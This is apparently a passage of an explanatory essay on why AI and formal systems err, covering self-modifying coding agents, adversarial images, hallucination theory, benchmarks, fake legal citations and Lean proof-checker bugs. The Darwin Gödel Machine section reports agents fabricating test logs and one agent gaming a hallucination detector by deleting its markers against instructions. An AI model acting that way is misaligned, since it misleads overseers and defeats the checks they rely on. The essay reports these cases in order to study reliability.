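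A logical inductor makes mistakes, but it cannot keep making the same easily detected mistake forever. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute much. The known algorithm for logical induction is also far too slow for practical use.

Probabilities also change the tiling problem. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would tile. Demski and colleagues proved several tiling results for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent responds to each situation as it would have wanted to commit to responding before it knew which situation it would face. Under certain assumptions, it never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. It needs to know only that it will make its later choices by the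 same rule, not what those choices will be.

Some of the assumptions are severe. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's later responses, and the outcome may depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as good as whichever option is really best, without knowing which option that will be. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent could hardly do this without working out many of the consequences of what it already knows.

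*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces that last assumption with one that allows an error, ε. The error does not grow during the proof, so the agent will not prefer a self-modification by more than ε. Any such preference disappears if the agent's estimates improve until ε approaches zero, but it may remain if they stop improving. This result comes closer to real machines than the earlier ones because it permits an agent that misjudges its own later choices. But all these theorems concern whether an agent would choose to change itself, and they do not cover accidental changes, such as a program error in a successor it meant to be a faithful copy.

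### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The first systems that successfully rewrote much of their own code did not rely on proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup can confuse a coding agent in another, even though adding the tool might seem sure to improve the agent. Their system makes the change and measures the results.

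The system begins with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it passes this stage. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

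Keeping the weaker versions was useful. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that did worse than their parents. A Gödel machine could have made those changes only after proving that they would be worthwhile.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model did not change, and the gains came from better ways of using it, such as replacing a piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. These changes also helped other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. One run took about two weeks.

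The agents also reported tests they had not run. In one case, the language model wrote out a command to run six tests, invented a log in which they all passed, and declared the problem fixed. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that the log then became part of the information the agent used, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

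The researchers tried to have the system fix its agents' habit of inventing tool output. They added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, it was probably imitating a tool's output instead of using the tool. Agents could score up to 2 for avoiding such hallucinations. One reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool results from its text. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from this agent. When the code was visible, agents defeated the measure more often.

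Proof would not have prevented this. A Gödel machine with this score as its utility function could have correctly proved that deleting the markers would raise the score. The fault was in the specification, as it was on the Ariane 5. Testing adds another weakness, since a high score may also be due to luck or to tasks that happen to suit the agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that a system that accepts changes according to a substitute for its real objective can get worse at the real objective, even if its goals stay the same. Improving the substitute is not enough to solve this problem, and the system also needs limits, such as a finite set of permitted changes.

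*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a change looks like an improvement only by luck. The system accepts a change only if there is strong enough statistical evidence of improvement, and it limits the total risk of error over a series of changes. With a total risk of 5%, for instance, it could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first change, 1.25% on the second, and so on, so that the chances shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within 5%. A strict limit makes the system reject some real improvements, and the guarantee covers only improvement on the chosen measure.

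### Successors in 2026

Later systems search for improvements differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to Schmidhuber's criterion, which included everything a rewrite would lead to. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that another recent system solved 78.3% of 60 tasks selected from SWE-bench. That system used a newer language model, so the score does not show how much of the gain over the Darwin Gödel Machine came from better self-improvement.

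*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the original, a fixed routine written by people turns an agent's test results into instructions for its next change. A hyperagent can rewrite that routine too, so it can change how it improves as well as how it does its tasks. The researchers tried hyperagents on programming, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot.

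| System | Task | First agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming (full Polyglot) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Programming (full Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting paper decisions | 0% | 71% |
| Hyperagents | Robot reward design (score) | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The rise from zero on paper decisions overstates the improvement, because the first agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the two new tasks by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348, which were not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' results. The hyperagents' main advantage was that nobody had to adapt them. They also developed general aids to self-improvement, such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. Hyperagents that had improved on paper decisions and robot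 rewards were much better than fresh ones at producing programs to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

The hyperagents still could not change the language model they ran on or the tests used to evaluate them. In the main experiments, people also fixed the rule for choosing parent agents. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

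## Why do neural networks and language models get things wrong?

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine made up a log of tests it had never run. The computer running it almost certainly did every multiplication correctly. The error came from the language model's weights, the numbers set during training.

A conventional program for telling wolves from dogs would contain rules a programmer chose, such as a test for muzzle length. A neural network starts with random weights. For each training picture, the training procedure calculates how far the output was from the right label and which way each weight would have to move to bring it closer, then moves them all slightly. After enough pictures the network gets most labels right, but the procedure doesn't check how, so the network can rely on any pattern that reduces the error, including the snow behind the wolves. A programmer couldn't fix this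 by deleting a line about snow, because the response to a white background comes from a great many weights acting together.

### Images that fool a network

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues, showed that these learned patterns can fail when a picture changes too slightly for a person to see. The researchers took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a particular wrong label. After such changes, the network labelled a school bus and several other subjects "ostrich". Researchers now call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

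Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation a year later. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If someone changes every number by ε, in whichever direction raises the score, and the average size of the weights is m, the score rises by

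150,528 × ε × m.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the average weight is 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds about 15 to it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.05. Ordinary testing therefore misses the problem, because almost all slightly altered pictures are harmless and only a deliberate search finds the others. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but the three researchers argued that they behave enough like one. In their best-known example, a network gave "panda" a probability of 58% for the original picture, then labelled the altered one a gibbon with 99% confidence.

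A network can learn real patterns from its training data and still be fooled by adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that it mislabels them. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made such pictures, labelled each one with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on these alone. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary pictures far better than chance. The faint patterns added to the pictures must therefore carry real information about what natural pictures show. A network that relies on these patterns, rather than on what people use to recognise a bus, fails when somebody changes the patterns but leaves the bus looking the same.

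Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different pictures. Taking a majority vote among several networks would therefore give limited protection, just as a vote among three Pentium chips with the same division flaw would not have caught the error.

### Good at common sense, bad at sums

Early AI programs could prove theorems but lacked everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a child's birthday party probably includes a cake. Language models learn such facts from training text that describes many parties, without anyone writing a rule, but at first they were surprisingly bad at arithmetic. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), got every two-digit addition in its test right, about 80% of three-digit additions and fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. It would probably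 have got the sample sum in Turing's 1950 paper wrong, since that sum also adds two five-digit numbers.

An ordinary addition program carries digits from one column to the next and works for numbers of any length. GPT-3 had to learn addition from text in which short sums recur but nearly all five-digit sums are missing, because there are about eight billion of them. The network could not use the built-in addition of the computer it ran on.

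Language models can also miscount letters, because they receive text in chunks called tokens rather than as individual letters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which it received as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

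Written reasoning also helped with arithmetic, and current models can write and run an ordinary program when they need an exact sum. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Models still occasionally get easy questions wrong. The best model scores 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

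### False statements from true examples

Adam Kalai and his colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their theory of such errors begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They generously assume that the text contains no falsehoods. A model could then avoid all errors by repeating training documents word for word, or by always answering "I don't know". But neither kind of model would be a good model of language, because a good one has to give sensible probabilities to sentences that were not in its training text.

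They relate this task to one that looks easier, which is sorting valid statements from false ones. Half of the statements in the sorting test come from the same source as the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that

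err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is how often the model produces a falsehood when it generates text, err_iiv is the share of the sorting test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates statements that it would accept and how often those statements occur in real text.

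The proof takes three steps:

1. The model gives every falsehood it wrongly accepts a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts 10% of all falsehoods, it must therefore generate them at least 10% of the time.
2. If it wrongly rejects 10% of the valid text, then about 10% of what it generates must also be statements it would reject, give or take δ. Valid statements can fill very little of that 10%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and together they reach at most |V|/|E|. Falsehoods fill the rest.
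3. Adding the two gives an error rate of about 20%. The sorting test was half valid statements and half falsehoods, so the model got 10% of it wrong, and the error rate in generation is about twice that.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is only about 0.5%. If δ is close to zero, a model that gets 10% of the sorting test wrong will generate falsehoods at least 19% of the time. δ is usually close to zero after the first stage of training. If a model gave the statements it accepts too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such corrections.

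This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ would be large. Their inequality applies to a model that has learned to imitate text well, before any further training to make it truthful.

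### Facts that appear only once

Some statements are easy to sort into correct and incorrect because they follow a pattern, such as the rules of spelling. Birthdays do not follow a pattern, so a model cannot work out a person's birthday if it was not in the training data. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing can estimate how much of this knowledge is missing. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

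In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it met once, but their number indicates how many others it never met, which people can still ask about. The exact theorem subtracts some small corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million examples.

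The theory depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala had no notion of truth based on meaning. In the paper's example, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate under that version whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Turing's errors of conclusion, by contrast, are false statements. The later theory is closer to his definition because it starts from a division of statements into valid ones and errors, but it still assumes that somebody has made that division.

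Missing facts are only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounted letters to a model poorly suited to the task. Some questions, such as what a strongly encrypted message means, are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time. A model may also be asked a question unlike those in its training text. If asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, it may answer the more familiar question of which material is heavier. Training text also contains falsehoods, which models can repeat.

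### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

After the first stage of training, companies train their models further, partly to make them answer questions well and stop making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

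Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of guessing right expects 0.1 points from a guess and none from declining, so it should guess. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess has an expected score of

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8,

and the model does better to decline. Even a penalty of one-ninth of a point is enough to remove any gain from a 10% guess.

Guessing can have a large effect on a model's ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each can reliably answer 500 and has a 10% chance of guessing any of the others correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 500. The one that always guesses scores about 550 and ranks higher, although it gives about 450 false answers.

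Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering. For a confidence threshold of t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which does not match its formula.) The table shows the expected score for answering, compared with 0 for declining.

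| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

They want these penalties in the main tests that companies compete on, since a separate test of hallucination will have little influence if every other test rewards bluffing. Letting a model search the web reduces errors but leaves the incentive in place, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty whenever the search finds nothing. The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of a particular model's hallucination comes from it.

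### Guesses or hallucinations?

Some people object to the word "hallucination". The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) that the term makes AI seem mad or incomprehensible, when it is doing what students do in exams. A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question guesses. Few students would answer "John Smith" to every question that asks for a name, even though it would occasionally be right, because they would be embarrassed. A model loses nothing by guessing during training, and it keeps guessing when people use it. Alexander thinks the puzzle is why models ever decline to answer, and his explanation is that companies train them to.

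Kalai and colleagues support part of this view. After GPT-4's first stage of training, the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, though the match was worse after further training. The model therefore contained information, after that first stage, about which answers were more likely to be wrong.

Alexander goes further and says that a model giving a false answer knows what it is doing, because internal features related to deception activate when it does so. But a model's internal activity could differ between true and false answers without the model knowing which are false. In 2001 Roberto Cabeza and colleagues found that part of the human brain responds differently to true and false memories, even when people sincerely report both as true.

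"Guess" is a good description of an invented birthday, because the model has no better answer available. It describes miscounted letters less well, since the word was in the question and a more careful method would have given the right count. It hardly describes errors on adversarial images, because the network can assign almost all of the probability to a wrong label.

### How often are current models wrong?

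OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has a 4.2% hallucination rate on the company's internal test, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini found that the figures in the announcement briefly changed to 2% and 9.4% before changing back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical documentation barely describes the test and does not give the number of questions. The figures are better evidence of improvement than of how often users will get a false answer.

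The testing firm Artificial Analysis publicly compares how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all wrong, partial and declined answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. The ranking of two other models illustrates Kalai's point about scoring. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

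| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but lower if each one loses a point. Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, but it also guesses more often when it doesn't have the answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found on an older set of questions that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than the earlier Fable 5, but also more likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining when it couldn't answer correctly, so the two Fable models had level net scores.

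Models have improved rapidly since late 2025. At that time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had one of 81%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than they were wrong. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

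Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) describes a Stanford study of known faults in language models. Nearly half of the faults had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three faults had grown worse, including a tendency to agree with the user.

### Invented cases in court

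Lawyers have provided the best-documented examples of people relying on hallucinations. In 2023 an American lawyer submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would warn other professionals, but he later called this naive (Willison, 2025).

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually a false citation. In May 2025 the list had 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By April 2026 Charlotin had identified 1,352. The legal technology company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases on the list as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

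The number of cases has grown about seventeenfold in under a year and a half, even though models have become less likely to invent references. Both trends are possible because more people now use AI to prepare legal documents, many do not use the newest models, and courts take time to reach a decision. The list does not show how many filings used AI without trouble, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

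Specialised tools help less than lawyers might expect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. It also describes a change to court rules that requires people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The rule suits fabricated cases because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. The sub-postmasters had no comparable way to check Horizon's figures. A subtler mistake, such as a slightly wrong summary of a real case, is less likely to reach Charlotin's list.

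### Forty-nine out of fifty

Language models have meanwhile become better than most experts at some kinds of exact reasoning. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that the models of the time failed to solve most of its research-level physics problems. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A world expert on the topic could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

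One problem was to work out how long a certain model of a black hole takes to reach a turning point known as the Page time. An expert would find a paper that had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program to solve them that correctly handles the points where the equations break down. Someone who had co-written that paper took about a day to do this. Two weaker AI models found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

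The researchers first thought Astra had made several more errors. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions, and that Astra's answers all matched the corrected ones. Astra had therefore made fewer errors than the experts. The experts may have made more errors than were found, since nobody would have noticed a mistake that Astra shared.

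Astra's one failure was a problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other model solved it either, and its terms had to be read rather loosely. Without the web, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly rejected two of the other four as impossible. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%. Some experts had also used AI to help with their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that a model had seen some of the material before.

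The same kind of system can solve a physics problem and still invent a birthday, because a birthday can't be worked out from other facts. An agent that does not know the answer to a physics problem can start from known equations, write a program and compare the result with a simpler case. The program does the arithmetic exactly, which makes up for the old weakness at sums. The equations also tend to appear in many papers, whereas an obscure person's birthday may appear in one obituary or nowhere. Astra's performance without the web suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

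The percentages also measure different things. The physics score covers all the questions, but Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate covers only those a model failed to answer correctly. A model that answered 98 out of 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to the other two would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The physics test gave no credit for admitting doubt, so the score shows how often Astra was right but not whether Astra could tell when it was wrong.

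The problems were also well defined, with answers the researchers could check. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are worse at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a more manageable problem when the original is too hard. Even for work made up entirely of calculations, 98% is not infallible. A project that needed 50 such results, each with an independent 2% chance of error, would get them all right only about 36% of the time unless somebody caught the mistakes.

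## Where can machine reasoning still be treated as certain?

Anyone who uses a system that gets 98% of its calculations right needs a way to find the other 2%. In mathematics, a proof checker can find the errors if the system writes its arguments as formal proofs, so even an AI that makes many mistakes can reach results that are close to certain.

### A small core that checks every step

Most of the code in a proof checker such as Lean helps people write proofs, for example by filling in obvious steps. Mistakes in this code should not matter, because no proof counts until a much smaller program, the kernel, has checked it, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The computer scientist Robin Milner devised an early version of this arrangement in the 1970s. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes his design, in which the rest of the program can create a theorem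 only by having the kernel apply its rules of inference.

Here is a complete proof in Lean:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) (a : A) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

A, B and C can be any statements, such as "this number is a multiple of 8", "it is a multiple of 4" and "it is even". The theorem has three premises: f is a proof that A implies B, g is a proof that B implies C, and a is a proof of A. The conclusion is C, and the second line is the proof. The kernel works through it from the inside:

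1. f turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and a is a proof of A, so "f a" is a proof of B.
2. g turns a proof of B into a proof of C, so "g (f a)" is a proof of C.
3. The stated conclusion is also C, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had skipped a step and written "g a", the kernel would have rejected it, because g needs a proof of B and a is a proof of A. The kernel would have done the same whether the author was a logician, a language model or a program generating random text. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) states that a proof that passes establishes its statement "without any need to read the proof itself". Thousands of failed attempts to find a proof use up only time and computing power.

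### What can still go wrong

A successful check is only as good as the things it depends on.

| What has to be right | How it could fail | Usual safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The kernel | A program error lets an invalid step through | Check again with kernels that other people wrote |
| The hardware and the software around the kernel | A fault changes the result or the display | Repeat the check on other machines and systems |
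| The axioms | They contradict one another, so anything follows | Allow only a short, well-studied list |
| The formal statement | It differs from the claim people care about | Have experts read the statement and its definitions |

Lean's kernel failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that when the kernel unpacked certain nested definitions, it dropped any part that the definition did not use, without checking that the part made sense. Kumar's file hid a meaningless expression in one of these unused parts. Anyone could have used the same trick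 to prove any statement, including 0 = 1. The developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the file. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, and the file exploited both. Paulson commented that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

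Independent checkers are therefore worth having, but they give less protection against an author who is looking for a file that passes them all. Kumar's file needed two bugs to coincide, which would hardly ever happen by chance. Breitner has not seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent deleted the markers to raise its score, which is a reason not to rely on his observation.

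A sound kernel does not help if people misread what is on the screen. Marc Ilunga of the security firm Trail of Bits found that a bug in how Lean handled text put reassuring blue ticks beside a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

Lean's developers responded to these bugs by applying proof to the checker itself, which reduces what must be taken on trust but can't eliminate it. As de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved it consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel that would let it accept a proof of 0 = 1. But the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. The compiler that turns con-leche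 into machine code could also contain an error, so Breitner reduced that risk by using AI to produce a second version in another programming language.

### Proving the wrong statement

A formal statement can be wrong in ways that no kernel can detect. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Users would soon discover this mistake, because no proof of the statement could pass the kernel's check.

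A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target, Karazoupis required that their sum minus the target be 0. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet this requirement for 20 and every larger even number. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it did prove the statement it was given, even though that statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

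*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) also warns that a file can pass even though its theorem is empty, because the theorem depends on a condition that nothing could satisfy. A correct theorem may also come with an exaggerated description. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland put its own 26 Lean files through the Xena Project's tests. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved.

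### The dispute over proving programs correct

In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped to end program errors by proving that each program met its specification. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked this hope in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, used it in their own work and found no mistake, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They saw little reason for the programmer to feel reassured.

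The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that he did not think a general election should decide whether a theorem was correct. A kernel gives a more practical answer, since it checks dull proofs as thoroughly as interesting ones. A good checker greatly reduces how much people have to read, but De Millo and his colleagues were right that people matter. The bugs in Lean were found because many people were attacking the kernel, and a misleading statement like Karazoupis's would be found only if somebody read it.

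The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can show what a program does on an abstract machine, but a real computer is a physical object whose behavior people can learn only by observing it. Turing had made much the same distinction in 1950. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, wrote an angry letter to the journal that published the paper. Researchers in the field already knew that their proofs depended on assumptions about the machine.

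Two later studies tested how well such proofs work in practice. In the first, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and looked for results that disagreed. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers found a few bugs in its unverified parts but none in the verified ones, even after about six years of processor time.

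One of CompCert's bugs resembled the Ariane 5 failure. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a value below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the proof could not rule out the mistake. The assembler, the program that handles the next stage, rejected the instruction.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined a harder case, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and for which the designers had proved important properties. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results, but none in the verified protocols. Most arose where the verified code interacted with the operating system, the network or the disk. For example, a proof might assume that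 the network never delivers a message twice, although real networks sometimes do.

These results support both sides. Proof removed the errors it covered, which testing had failed to do in the other compilers. Many of the remaining errors were mismatches between the formal description and the real machine, as Fetzer would have expected.

### Fallible search and reliable checking

The AI proofs of 2026 combine a search that makes many mistakes with a check that makes very few. Without the check, mistakes get through. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers. The Xena Project reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of them, which came without Lean code, because of a sign error.

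The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how much difference the check can make. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it while studying when quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones. It concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

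f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a variable is the squared change in f when that variable flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. No other variable has an influence above 0.02. The conjecture is that some variable always has a fairly large influence, however many variables there are, unless the polynomial hardly varies or has a very high degree.

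A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind in the bits of its input. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential bit it hasn't yet read, and it will soon have a good estimate of the quantum computer's answer for most inputs. A quantum computer therefore could not answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

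In 2019 two mathematicians posted a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, called it approachable and clear, though he had not yet studied it carefully, and it was later found to be wrong. In 2026 a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he did not yet understand this proof, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it.

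People misunderstood the result despite the certificate. Aaronson complained that a computer scientist had told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem covers one kind of speed-up, which Aaronson and Ambainis had never expected to exist, and does not affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers.

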